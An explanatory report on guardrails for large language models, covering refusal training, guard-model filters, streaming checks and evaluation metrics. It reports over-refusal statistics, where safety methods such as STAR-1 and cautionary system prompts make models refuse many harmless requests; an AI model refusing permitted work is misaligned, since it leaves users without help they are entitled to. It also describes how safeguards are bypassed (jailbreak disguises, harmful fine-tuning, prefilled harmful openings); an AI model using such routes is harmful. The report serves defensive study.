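# Guardrails for large language models beyond refusal, in one language, in many, and with images and sound

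## What is a guardrail, and where can it act?

A guardrail for a large language model is any mechanism, inside the model or around it, meant to prevent harmful output. A large language model is a program, such as the one behind ChatGPT, that produces text in response to written requests. Without guardrails, it will readily produce instructions for violence or fraud. The most familiar guardrail is refusal training, in which developers use examples or rewards to train the model to decline harmful requests. Other guardrails check a request before the model receives it, alter the computation while the model runs, or inspect the answer before the user sees it.

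Some researchers use the word more narrowly. The survey *Safeguarding Large Language Models* (Dong, Mu and colleagues, 2024) defines a guardrail as an algorithm that takes a model's input or output and determines whether and how to act on it to reduce risk. This definition would exclude refusal training, which happens inside the model before anyone uses it. The wider sense makes it possible to compare a filter with a change to the model's own workings, since developers can now choose either for the same job.

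This report is mainly about what models write. Agents, which are models that use tools to run code, browse the web or change files, can do damage through their actions even when their text looks harmless. Guarding those actions is largely a separate problem.

### How a model writes

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The question "How do I kill a Python process?" comes to roughly eight of them. As Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, the model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes it through a stack of layers. Every layer has two parts. Its attention heads give each token up to the current one a weight, and bring over information in proportion to those weights. A feed-forward network then transforms the current token's vector by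 itself. Both parts add their results to what was already there, so if *h* is the vector after layer ℓ, *a* the contribution of the attention heads and *f* that of the feed-forward network,

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + a_\ell + f_\ell$$

The vector at a given layer and token is called an activation. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) describes a model of ordinary size, with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each activation. An eight-token question to such a model produces just over a million of these numbers.

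Information flows in one direction only. A token can draw on the tokens before it and never on those after it, so the activation at "kill" is the same whether the sentence goes on to "a person" or to "a Python process". Only the last token has access to the whole question, and the model predicts the next token from there. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the formula:

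$$p(x_{t+1} \mid x_{\le t}) = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(h_L))$$

LN rescales the final activation, and the matrix $W_U$ converts it into one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. If the vocabulary had only two words, "Sorry" with a score of 4 and "Sure" with a score of 2, "Sorry" would get a probability of 88 percent and "Sure" 12 percent. The program picks a token, usually by a weighted random draw, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities at each step. Since every token becomes context for the next, an early token can strongly affect the rest of the answer.

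### Five places to act

A guardrail can act on the model's weights, the incoming prompt, the activations, the choice of each token, or the finished answer. Surveys often use coarser divisions. *A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Si, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts methods that need no training into input, internal and output levels, and groups weights and activations under "internal". Separating the two is useful because a change to the weights is in place before any request arrives, while a change to the activations can depend on the request.

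*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), a set of test questions, includes a good pair of examples to follow through all five. One is a request for help killing a person, and the other is about killing a Python process, which is programmers' term for shutting down a program written in the Python language.

The weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, in the matrices that the model applies at each layer. Refusal training adjusts them so that the model gives high scores to openings such as "I can't" after the question about a person, but gives an ordinary technical answer to the question about Python. Weight editing changes the same numbers directly, without a full training run. Either way, the guardrail is part of the model and needs no extra program. But it can be too sensitive to particular words, a problem that Röttger and colleagues call lexical overfitting and blame for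 many wrong refusals. Their example is Meta's Llama 2, which in 2023 treated "Where can I buy a can of coke?" as a request for illegal drugs.

A guardrail can check the prompt when it arrives. A rule that blocks the word "kill" would stop both questions. A guard model, which is a separate model that labels text safe or unsafe, can use the whole sentence and allow the programmer's question. Blocking a prompt at this point also saves the cost of running the main model, as Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) note in *SoK*, which compares guardrails against jailbreaks (inputs designed to make a model produce what its safeguards should prevent). Developers can also add standing instructions to the prompt that tell the model to be careful. Röttger and colleagues tested this on a small model from the French company Mistral. The model fully or partly refused 4 of 250 harmless questions without the instructions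 and 47 with them, though the instructions also reduced unsafe answers. Si and colleagues tested input-level methods and likewise found fewer unsafe answers but more refusals of harmless questions, along with some loss of truthfulness.

Inside the model, a guardrail can read the activations with a probe, a small classifier that works on these numbers instead of the text. It can also change them by steering, which adds or removes a vector while the model runs. Both methods depend on the activations carrying a usable signal of harm. In *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for this signal by running a small open model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, on two questions, one about making a bomb and one about making a cake. They then copied activations from the bomb run into the cake run, one token position and three neighbouring layers at a time, and checked whether the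 model refused to help with the cake.

Copies from the tokens before "bomb" had no effect, because the two questions are identical up to that word. Copies from "bomb" itself had a strong effect even in the early layers. The effect peaked at the question mark that follows, in the middle layers, then faded and only partly recovered at the last token. After some copies, the model began with "I'm", as in "I'm sorry", but continued with "I'm happy", so the team counted only complete refusals. Forty pairs of questions gave the same general pattern. This is better evidence than a correlation, because the copied numbers changed the answer, but the model has only three billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. If larger models work similarly, a probe on the Python question should find little signal at "process" and after it, and a probe that reads only the last token will miss the signal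 where it is strongest.

*Undercurrent* (2026) describes a system for running probes on live models and presents probes as a complement to text filters. A filter works with any model, including one available only through a remote interface, but it can examine only the text. Probes can act at every token, though they need access to the model's internals.

A decoding-time method changes the scores just before the program picks a token. In the two-word example above, taking 3 off the score for "Sure" cuts its probability from 12 percent to under 1 percent. This is the desired effect for the question about a person, but the method has to leave the scores unchanged for the Python question. It therefore has to estimate what kind of answer each candidate token would lead to, and do so at every step while the user waits. Si and colleagues found that output-level methods, which in their grouping also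 include methods that rewrite a draft, improve safety modestly and usually reduce usefulness only a little.

The last place a guardrail can intervene is the finished answer, where it no longer has to predict what the model will write. A few lines on ending a stuck program are plainly safe, even if the programmer asked how to "kill" it. If an answer contains a method of killing someone, the guardrail can replace it with a stock sentence or send it back for rewriting. Waiting for the finished answer causes delay, however. Many services show an answer as the model writes it, so they have to check it in chunks because a check at the end would come too late.

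Where someone can place a guardrail depends on their access to the model. A business that builds on someone else's closed model can normally check prompts and finished answers. The developer can also work on the weights, activations or token scores, but outsiders can usually do this only if the developer has published the weights.

### Two senses of "beyond refusal"

"Beyond refusal" can describe the mechanism or the answer. A filter that blocks the question about killing a person and prints "Sorry, I cannot assist with that" uses a mechanism beyond refusal training, but the user still gets a refusal. Conversely, developers can use ordinary training to teach a model safe completion, which means giving an answer that helps as far as safety allows. Such a model might withhold any method, ask whether someone is in danger and point to emergency help. Some decoding-time and steering methods aim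 for both a new mechanism and a more useful answer.

Scoring rules can blur the distinction. Röttger and colleagues count an answer that offers only alternatives as a full refusal. That seems fair for harmless questions, since the user should have gotten what they asked for and did not. The same rule, applied to harmful questions, would group a curt "no" with a useful redirection.

This framing is recent. The survey by Dong and colleagues, published in *Artificial Intelligence Review* in 2025, concentrates on products such as Meta's Llama Guard and Nvidia's NeMo Guardrails, which sit between the user and the model. Meanwhile, research was moving toward methods that act inside the model. Si and colleagues looked at 27 papers on training-free methods and saw the emphasis shift from prompts in late 2023 to decoding in 2024, and then to activations and weights.

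Two tutorials in 2025 took the wider view. Rebedea, Derczynski and colleagues (2025) taught *Guardrails and Security for LLMs* in July at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). Their slides sort safety work by whether it happens in training, while the model runs, or afterwards, and the schedule set aside 25 minutes each for other languages and for steering. Banerjee, Hazra and Mukherjee (2025) taught *Beyond Guardrails* in December at IJCNLP-AACL, a joint conference on language processing with an Asia-Pacific focus. They argued for going past "refuse-lists" to defences inside the model, and organised the field by one language, many languages, and images with text. Their outline also suggests that a model should follow a refusal with "safe, educational alternatives". The outline shows where some researchers thought the field was heading, but it doesn't prove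 that the methods work, and five of the seven papers it presents as solutions are the presenters' own.

### Counting failures

Tests of guardrails mostly measure two rates. The attack success rate is the share of harmful test requests that obtain a harmful answer. The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless test requests that the system declines. Neither rate means much alone, because a model that refused everything would have an attack success rate of zero but an over-refusal rate of 100 percent.

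XSTest measures both failures to refuse harmful questions and refusals of harmless ones. It contains 200 harmful questions and 250 harmless ones with similar wording. In 2023 OpenAI's GPT-4 failed to refuse one of the 200 harmful questions, a rate of 0.5 percent if that answer was in fact harmful. It fully refused 16 of the 250 harmless questions and partly refused 5 more, for an over-refusal rate of 8.4 percent. Llama 2, with Meta's original standing instructions, fully refused 95 and partly refused 54, for a rate of 59.6 percent. Counting only full refusals lowers Llama 2's rate to 38 percent, so the definition of over-refusal matters a good deal. GPT-4's 0.5 percent indicates very little about how it would fare against a jailbreak, because the harmful questions were undisguised.

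Combining guardrails lowers the attack success rate but raises the over-refusal rate. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), an interim volume of the International AI Safety Report, calls this practice defence-in-depth. In a hypothetical system, a prompt filter sits in front of a model with refusal training. Of 200 harmful requests, the filter stops 150 and the model refuses 40 of the remaining 50. Ten requests get harmful answers, so the attack success rate is 5 percent, compared with the 25 percent that the filter alone missed. Of 250 harmless requests, the filter wrongly stops 10 and the model wrongly declines 15 of the rest, so the over-refusal rate is 10 percent. The second guardrail also gives less protection if the disguise that gets a request past the filter works on the model too.

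A guardrail's measured performance can depend as much on the test conditions as on the guardrail itself. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025, skilled attackers given ten tries could still get past a model's safeguards about half the time. If the tries were independent, a success rate of only 7 percent per try would produce that result, so success rates for one try and for ten are not comparable. If a guardrail raises an alarm when a score passes a threshold, lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also stops more harmless requests. Hu and colleagues therefore set each detector's threshold so that 10 percent of XSTest's harmless questions trigger a false alarm, then compare how many attacks each one catches.

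## Why is training a model to refuse not enough?

Refusal training starts from a base model, which has learned only to continue text. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, gave 330 harmful instructions to the base version of Llama 2 and got harmful answers to 69 percent of them. The chat version, which Meta had trained to refuse, gave no harmful answers. The training works very well on plainly worded requests, but it has weaknesses that come from what it rewards.

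### What the training rewards

The first step is supervised fine-tuning. Developers pair harmful requests with refusals and adjust the weights to make each refusal more probable. For a request *x* and a refusal made up of the tokens $y_1, y_2, \dots$, they minimise

$$-\sum_t \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position *t*. If the model gives the first word of "I cannot help with that" a probability of 5 percent, that word adds 3.0 to the total. At 95 percent it adds only 0.05. The formula scores every later word on the assumption that the answer so far is a refusal.

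The second step trains the model on preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model writes several answers, people choose the ones they prefer, and a second model learns to predict their choices. Its predictions become the reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) gets a similar effect from pairs of better and worse answers, without the second model. In Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, an AI model compares the answers using written principles. Since the reward is for the answer as a whole, a model can score well however it arrives at a refusal.

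Qi and colleagues argue that the easiest way for training to make a model refuse is to change only the opening words of its responses. People who write example refusals don't begin with half a harmful answer and then stop, so supervised training contains no such cases. Reinforcement learning grades what the model itself writes, and once a model opens with "I cannot" every time, it almost never produces a harmful opening, so it is almost never penalized for what it would write after one.

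### Safety in the first few tokens

The chat version of Llama 2 began 96 percent of its answers to the 330 instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize." Qi and colleagues tested the effect of such words alone by starting the base model's answers with "I apologize, but I cannot" and letting it continue. The base model had no safety training, yet its rate of harmful answers fell from 69 to 2 percent. For the base version of Google's Gemma, the rate fell from 85 to 1 percent.

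The same shortcut leaves the rest of a harmful answer almost untouched. If $h_1$ is the first token of a harmful answer *h*, and $h_{>1}$ is everything after it,

$$p(h \mid x) = p(h_1 \mid x)\; p(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

The probability that a model gives a harmful answer is the probability that it starts one, multiplied by the probability that it continues once it has started. Training can bring this product to zero by lowering only the first probability, even if the model would always continue. A comparison of chat and base models on the same harmful answers found that their predictions differed mostly in the first few tokens. When an answer already contained five tokens of harmful text, the chat version of Llama 2 went on to give a harmful answer 42 percent of the time. With 40 tokens, it did so 57 percent of the time.

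To fix this, they trained the model on 256 artificial examples, each consisting of a harmful request, up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer, and then a refusal. They also included ordinary instructions to keep the model useful. The 42 percent fell to 3 percent and the 57 percent to under 5, while the model's score on a test of general usefulness dropped only slightly. The success rate of an automated jailbreak that works through the prompt fell less on the same harmful instructions, from 36.5 to 18.4 percent. Shallowness therefore explains part of the weakness but probably not all of it.

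Llama 2 and the first Gemma are old models, but researchers are still working on the problem. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) trains a model on preferences in stages and measures how strongly it suppresses each token of an unsafe answer. Average suppression between the 20th and 100th tokens was 3.3 after standard DPO and 9.0 after staged training. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a model's activations carry a clearer sign of harm the longer a harmful answer continues. The researchers inserted the marker that opens the assistant's turn partway through the answer, and the sign was strong mainly at that marker and weak at the words of the answer itself. The model may therefore have the information it needs to stop but fail to use it.

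### What later training undoes

Businesses often fine-tune a chat model on their own material, such as summaries or database queries. Qi and colleagues measured how this affects refusals. Llama 2's harmful answer rate rose from 1.5 percent to 23.4 percent after fine-tuning on summaries of conversations, 15.4 percent after database queries and 3.3 percent after school mathematics, though none of this material was harmful. Gemma's rate rose only from 1.8 percent to at most 2.9 percent, so the loss of refusals depends on the model as well as the data. Fine-tuning on a hundred deliberately harmful examples raised the rate to 89 percent for Llama 2 and 82 percent for Gemma.

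The first few tokens matter here too. In the harmful case, the examples open with words that the chat model considers very unlikely, so the largest corrections fall on just the positions that its safety depends on. The team's countermeasure shrinks those corrections. It multiplies the usual adjustment for each token by

$$w_t = 2\,\sigma\!\left(\beta_t \log \frac{p_{\text{original}}(y_t)}{p_{\text{new}}(y_t)}\right)$$

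where σ is a function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and equals one half at zero, and $\beta_t$ sets the strictness at position *t*. The weight is 1 at the start. Suppose that fine-tuning has made a token ten times as likely as it was in the original model. With the strict setting of 2, which the team used for the second to fifth tokens, the weight drops to about 0.02. With the loose setting of 0.1 that applied from the sixth token on, it is still 0.89. Llama 2's harmful answer rate after the summaries was then 3.2 percent instead of 23.4, and its summaries were nearly as good. After the hundred harmful examples it was 4.6 percent instead of 89.

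A company that sells fine-tuning as a service can impose this rule on its customers, but not on people who download the weights and train the model on their own computers. The underlying problem also remains. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on harmless recordings weakens the safeguards of models that take sound, and that how much it does so depends on the component that encodes the audio.

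### The wording of a request

A refusal should depend on what someone is asking for, but training can make it depend on the wording instead. This can lead a model to refuse harmless questions that contain alarming words, a problem called lexical overfitting. It also allows jailbreaks, which disguise a harmful request so that the model answers it. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) calls jailbreaks a failure of invariance, because the model's answer changes with the wording even though the harmful intent stays the same. The paper's method pairs 100 harmful requests with disguised versions and trains the model to refuse the disguised versions just as it refuses the plain ones. The developer still has to supply examples of disguises, so the approach depends on how well the training generalizes to new ones.

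A model trained to refuse harmful requests sometimes has no harmful wording to react to. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested a model with seven billion parameters on harmful requests that it had to piece together from a long text. The study also tested two versions of the model with extra safety measures, SafePath and STAR-1. Both handled every case safely when the harmful request appeared whole, but were less reliable when they had to infer it. The measures also made the model much less useful, raising its refusals of harmless requests on the XSTest benchmark from 1.6 percent to 41.2 percent with SafePath and 36.4 percent with STAR-1.

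### Teaching the policy itself

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) attributes many failures to two features of earlier training, that models had to respond at once and that they had to guess the rules from labelled examples. In RLHF and Constitutional AI, any written rules serve only to produce the labels, and the model being trained never gets the text. OpenAI's answer to many of these failures was to teach the text of the rules to reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer.

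OpenAI first trains a model to be helpful, without any safety data. It then puts the relevant part of its safety policy in the prompt and has the model reason about a request and answer it. It keeps the examples whose reasoning and answers score well under the policy, removes the policy from their prompts, and fine-tunes the model on them, so that the model learns to recall and apply the rules without being shown them. Finally, it trains the model with reinforcement learning, using a reward model with access to the policy to score answers. A policy can also specify when to give a safe completion instead of a refusal. OpenAI reported that its o1 model resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o and rival models of the time while refusing fewer harmless requests.

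*STAR-1* (2025) is a public version of the idea, with about 1,000 training examples. It sets out a policy for each of eight categories of harm, with an objective and rules for how to respond. Its public release let outsiders test the approach, and their results are much less encouraging than OpenAI's.

Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, ran four open reasoning models on 2,500 harmful and 2,885 harmless requests. A probe that read the activation at the first token of the chain of thought predicted whether the model would refuse with a balanced accuracy of 76 to 88 percent (guessing would give 50). This alone is not concerning, since many requests are easy to judge. The team also cut off the reasoning after its first fifth and generated several answers from that point, and nearly all of them came out the same way. In 15 to 34 percent of runs, the text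 of the reasoning switched between refusing and complying at least once, but most of these switches had no measurable effect on the answer.

They then tested existing defences, including STAR-1. The table gives results for three of the models, in percent.

| Model | Harmful requests answered, before | After STAR-1 | Harmless requests refused, before | After STAR-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 86.9 | 41.0 | 6.0 | 45.5 |
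| Phi-4-Reasoning | 47.3 | 35.8 | 38.5 | 45.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 26.5 | 71.7 | 44.9 | 14.8 |

The harmful requests were deliberately difficult, so the rates don't describe ordinary use. STAR-1 made two models more inclined to refuse everything and OpenAI's GPT-OSS more inclined to answer everything. The GPT-OSS result resembles the damage from harmless fine-tuning, as if a thousand new examples had displaced some of OpenAI's earlier training.

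Old behaviour can also remain after the new training. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, trained small models on policy reasoning written by stronger ones, then generated eight answers to each harmful request. Many requests that had drawn an unsafe answer drew safe ones in more than half of the tries. The unsafe answers also had activations closer to those of the original model before safety training. Choosing the answer least like the original model cut attack success rates by an average of 28 to 35 percent on three test sets. However, it lowered scores by about 8 percent on a mathematics test and 11 percent on a general knowledge test, and it requires generating eight answers to every question. All the trained models had 14 billion parameters or fewer, so the result may not hold for the largest models.

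### What the leading models do now

Refusal training at the leading companies has improved a good deal. *A Safety Report*, an evaluation from early 2026, gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 an average safe rate of 92 percent on standard benchmarks and Google's Gemini 3 Pro 88 percent. In a later, harder set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). About one jailbreak in twelve still got past the model itself.

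Comparisons of this kind can make the newer model look better than it is. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that the company designed its fixed jailbreak prompts to defeat earlier models, so those models' lower scores are expected. Half of the prompts came from an attacking program that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training, which makes it less likely that Astra had just learned to recognise its attackers. Astra also refused fewer harmless requests than its predecessors, which is progress on the trade-off that STAR-1 failed to overcome.

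Newer models don't always refuse harmful requests more reliably than older ones, however. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a model that rarely refused harmless requests but responded badly to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. SecureBio, a group that tests AI models for biological risks, reported a clearer case in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). With its external biology filters switched off, an early version of the model rarely refused requests on one dangerous task. Earlier test versions, including one of GPT-6 Astra, had not shown this weakness. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every time.

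### A separate check and a changeable rule

Throughout SecureBio's testing, the versions with full production safeguards refused every request on that task, even while the model's own refusals were failing. Better training can make such failures rarer, but it cannot provide a second, separate check. A trained refusal comes from the same weights as the harmful answer it is meant to prevent, so an input that misleads the model can also disable the refusal. A separate filter can fail too, but not necessarily on the same requests.

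Training also fixes the rules in advance. A model that has memorized a policy needs more training when the policy changes. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 and Fable 5 handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models did. It largely dealt with the problem by rewriting the standing instructions on its website, and left the training to later releases. Developers can train some flexibility into a model, as OpenAI did when it taught Astra to apply a stricter boundary to users flagged as high-risk, but they have to plan for it. External safeguards let developers offer the same model under different rules. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model, but Anthropic blocks high-risk biology work for the general public on Fable 5.1 and relaxes that block for vetted life scientists on Mythos 5.1.

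## How do filters that read prompts and answers work?

The simplest filter is a list of forbidden words. Nguyen, Kavumba and colleagues note in their 2025 survey, *Foundation Models as Guardrails*, that such lists are fast and easy to inspect but often miss context, paraphrases and new attacks. Developers have therefore turned to guard models, most of which are fine-tuned language models.

### Building a guard model

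Meta's Llama Guard set the pattern for these filters in December 2023. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) defines six kinds of harm: violence and hate, sexual content, illegal weapons, controlled substances, self-harm, and the planning of other crimes. It gives guidelines for each on what is and isn't acceptable. If a user hints at self-harm, for instance, the guidelines treat any answer without links to health resources as inappropriate, even a supportive one.

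The team took prompts from a public Anthropic dataset and had a Llama model write both cooperative and refusing answers. Meta's red team, which attacks systems to test them, then labelled every prompt and answer. This produced 13,997 pairs, though only 89 of the prompts were about self-harm. The team fine-tuned the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 on three quarters of the data and used the rest for testing.

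The guard receives the taxonomy, the conversation and an instruction to judge either the user's message or the assistant's. In Meta's example, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the assistant suggests stealing one from a zoo, so the prompt is safe but the answer is unsafe. The guard's first token is "safe" or "unsafe", and a second line lists any categories violated. The probability that the first token is "unsafe" serves as a score. If the score is 0.7, a filter with a threshold of 0.5 stops the message and one with a threshold of 0.9 lets it through.

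Recall is the share of harmful messages that a filter flags, and precision is the share of flagged messages that are harmful. Inan and colleagues scored filters by averaging precision over all levels of recall, with a maximum score of 1. On Meta's own test prompts, Llama Guard scored 0.945 and OpenAI's moderation service 0.764. On OpenAI's test set, OpenAI's service scored slightly higher, with 0.856 to Llama Guard's 0.847. Such scores depend partly on whether the filter and the test define harm the same way. When the team added a few examples of OpenAI's categories to Llama Guard's prompt, its score on OpenAI's test set rose to 0.872.

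Early guards did badly on jailbreaks. Rao, Han and colleagues (2024), in *WildGuard*, measured this with F1, which combines precision *P* and recall *R*:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Llama Guard 2, Meta's second version, scored 86 out of 100 on plainly worded prompts and 46 on disguised ones. The team, mostly from the Allen Institute for AI, trained a seven-billion-parameter guard on about 87,000 examples, including disguised versions of both harmful and harmless requests. This guard scored 85.5 on disguised prompts, and 77 when the team left the artificial disguised examples out of training.

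In one test, WildGuard filtered the prompts and answers of a model that, without a filter, complied with 79.8 percent of 2,000 jailbreaks. With WildGuard, 2.4 percent of the jailbreaks succeeded, and the system refused only one of 250 harmless prompts. With Llama Guard 2 as the filter, 53.1 percent succeeded. The test gives WildGuard an advantage, however, because the same attack-writing method produced both the jailbreaks in its training data and those in the test.

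WildGuard also labels whether an answer is a refusal. A guard that checks only for harm can't detect over-refusal, because a reply such as "I can't help with violence" is harmless even when the user just wants to kill a Python process.

### Graded labels and streaming text

A guard with only two labels, "safe" and "unsafe", has to assign one of them to every borderline case, and test sets differ on which is correct. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from the Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba, adds a third label, "controversial". To find such cases, the team split its 1.19 million training examples in half. On each half it trained one model that leaned towards "safe" and another that leaned towards "unsafe", and ran both on the other half. The team labelled examples "controversial" when the two models disagreed. A business can treat that label as unsafe (strict mode) or as safe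 (loose mode).

The choice between strict and loose mode makes a big difference. On Nvidia's Aegis test prompts, the eight-billion-parameter version scored an F1 of 91 in strict mode and 76 in loose. On OpenAI's test set, it scored 69 in strict mode and 81 in loose. The team's reported average of 90.0 over seven English prompt sets uses the better mode for each set. With a single mode throughout, the same figures average 86.2 (strict) or 86.3 (loose), about level with the 85.8 the team measured for WildGuard.

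A second, streaming version of Qwen3Guard checks an answer while the main model is still writing it. A small classifier on the guard's last layer labels each token as it arrives. An ordinary guard would have to reread the whole answer with every new chunk, which takes longer as the answer grows.

To train the filter, the team needed to know where in an answer the harm begins. They had several models continue the answer from each token. A token counted as the start of harm only if at least 85 percent of the continuations were unsafe or controversial and a judge model also rated the text up to that token as unsafe. Without the judge, harmless openings that models tend to continue in harmful ways would have counted as harmful.

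The guard raises an alarm after two suspect tokens in a row. In 86 percent of 813 test answers, the first token it flagged was in the sentence that human annotators had marked as the start of the problem. When the text included a chain of thought, the guard detected the harm within the first 128 tokens in 67 percent of cases. Its F1 score on finished English answers was 81, compared with 84 for the version that reads the full text before judging it. The guard's maker reported these figures. Even an early alarm can come after the user has read part of a harmful sentence.

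Developers can also use a guard's ratings as a reward in training. When the Qwen team rewarded a small model only for answers that Qwen3Guard labelled safe, WildGuard rated all the model's answers safe but classified 97 percent as refusals. When the team added a score for helpfulness and a penalty for refusing, refusals fell to 5 percent and 98 percent of answers were still rated safe.

### Policies written at the time of use

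A conventional classifier learns its policy from labelled examples, so a new rule requires new labels and more training. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents an open model that takes the policy as an input. A gaming forum could write a rule about posts that discuss cheating, submit it with each post, and get back a label and the model's reasoning. OpenAI trained this approach by rewarding a model for matching the judgements of human experts.

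OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard comes in two sizes, with 20 and 120 billion parameters. The *Technical Report* (2025) describes an internal test in which a model had to label each text correctly under several policies at once. The larger version labeled 46.3 percent of texts correctly under every policy and the smaller 43.6 percent, about the same as the much larger GPT-5 at 43.2 percent. These scores are low partly because one wrong label makes the whole text count as wrong. With ten policies, a model that was right 93 percent of the time on each would get all ten right for only about half the texts, if its errors were independent. OpenAI also acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and that reasoning about every message is slow and expensive.

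Shieldstral, which the French company Mistral AI released in August 2026, accepts written policies without the reasoning. *Shieldstral* (Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues, 2026) turns every task into a yes-or-no question, such as "Does this content promote physical violence?" The guard computes a score for each answer, and softmax turns the two scores into a probability of "yes". The text passes if this probability is below the standard threshold of 0.5.

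It is difficult to make the model answer the specific question it was given rather than judge whether the text is bad in general. Many of the 54 million training samples therefore pair one harmful text with several questions. A passage about kidnapping gets "yes" for kidnapping but "no" for physical violence. On a development set of unfamiliar categories, a version trained only on public data scored an F1 of 61. Adding 4.4 million of these pairs, written by a language model, raised the score to 84.

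In Mistral's final test of unfamiliar categories, Shieldstral scored 91.3 and the 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss-safeguard scored 94.1. On ordinary text benchmarks, both averaged 84.9. Shieldstral has only three billion parameters and, according to Mistral AI's *Introducing Shieldstral*, runs on a single graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory. But ten of the twelve broad areas in the test of unfamiliar categories had a rough counterpart in the training data, so the result is little evidence of how well Shieldstral would apply a rule as unusual as the gaming forum's.

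### The same guards in one test

Guard makers choose their own test sets and settings, so their figures are hard to compare. Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026) ran 35 open guards through one testing program for their paper *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*. They work for HiveTraceLab, which makes a rival guard, so the comparison isn't neutral, but they took each guard's prompt format and settings from its maker. The table gives some of their results, with F1 out of 100. Aegis 2.0 is a newer version of Nvidia's test set, and ToxicChat contains real messages to a chatbot.

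| Guard | Parameters (billions) | Aegis 2.0 prompts | Aegis 2.0 answers | ToxicChat | Median time per check (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 12 | 71 | 63 | 26 | 86 |
| Qwen3Guard | 8 | 86 | 84 | 58 | 153 |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.6 | 85 | 82 | 55 | 37 |
| Shieldstral | 3 | 85 | 81 | 61 | 15 |
| HiveTraceGuard-Pro | 0.6 | 82 | 80 | 51 | 14 |

Size matters surprisingly little here, with the smallest Qwen3Guard scoring within two or three points of one more than ten times as large. Shieldstral is fast partly because it produces only one token, whereas Qwen3Guard writes out its label and category. Speed also depends on the setup, and HiveTraceGuard-Pro took 33 milliseconds in a different configuration.

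In tests by Oblakov and colleagues, the larger Qwen3Guard's score on the Aegis prompts matched the Qwen team's figure. On ToxicChat it scored 58, while the Qwen team reported 69 in strict mode and 83 in loose mode. Oblakov and colleagues warn that a low score can come from the way their program ran a guard or from the test set. A difference of a few points between guards in separate reports is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

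### False alarms in real traffic

Harmful messages are usually rarer in real traffic than in test sets, so a larger share of a filter's alarms are false in real use. Suppose a service receives a million messages, of which 1,000 are harmful, and its filter catches 95 percent of the harmful messages and wrongly flags 1 percent of the harmless ones. The filter raises 950 correct alarms and 9,990 false ones, so only 8.7 percent of its alarms are correct.

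In general, if a share $\pi$ of messages is harmful, and the filter has recall *r* and wrongly flags a share *f* of harmless messages, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\,\pi}{r\,\pi + f\,(1-\pi)}$$

On a test set where half the messages are harmful, the same filter would have a precision of 99 percent and an F1 of 97. On the million messages, its F1 is only 16. For half of its alarms on those messages to be correct, it would have to flag fewer than 1 in 1,000 harmless messages without losing any recall.

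Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more harm. How much more depends on the guard, particularly on whether it reasons before it judges. In the Apple study *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter Llama model to write out its reasoning before labelling a text safe or unsafe. They averaged its results over nine test sets at the default threshold of 0.5 and at stricter ones. The last two columns of the table apply their rates to the million messages above.

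| Setting | Harmful caught (%) | Harmless flagged (%) | Correct alarms | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, default threshold | 76.9 | 15.3 | 769 | 152,847 |
| Reasoning, stricter | 46.0 | 5 | 460 | 49,950 |
| Reasoning, stricter still | 32.2 | 3 | 322 | 29,970 |
| Reasoning, strictest | 13.8 | 1 | 138 | 9,990 |
| No reasoning, strictest | 40.0 | 1 | 400 | 9,990 |

Several of the test sets include harmless texts chosen because they look harmful, so ordinary traffic should produce fewer false alarms than the table shows. In the last two rows, reasoning made the guard more accurate overall, but with false alarms held to 1 percent, the reasoning guard caught only about a third as much harm as the guard that answered directly.

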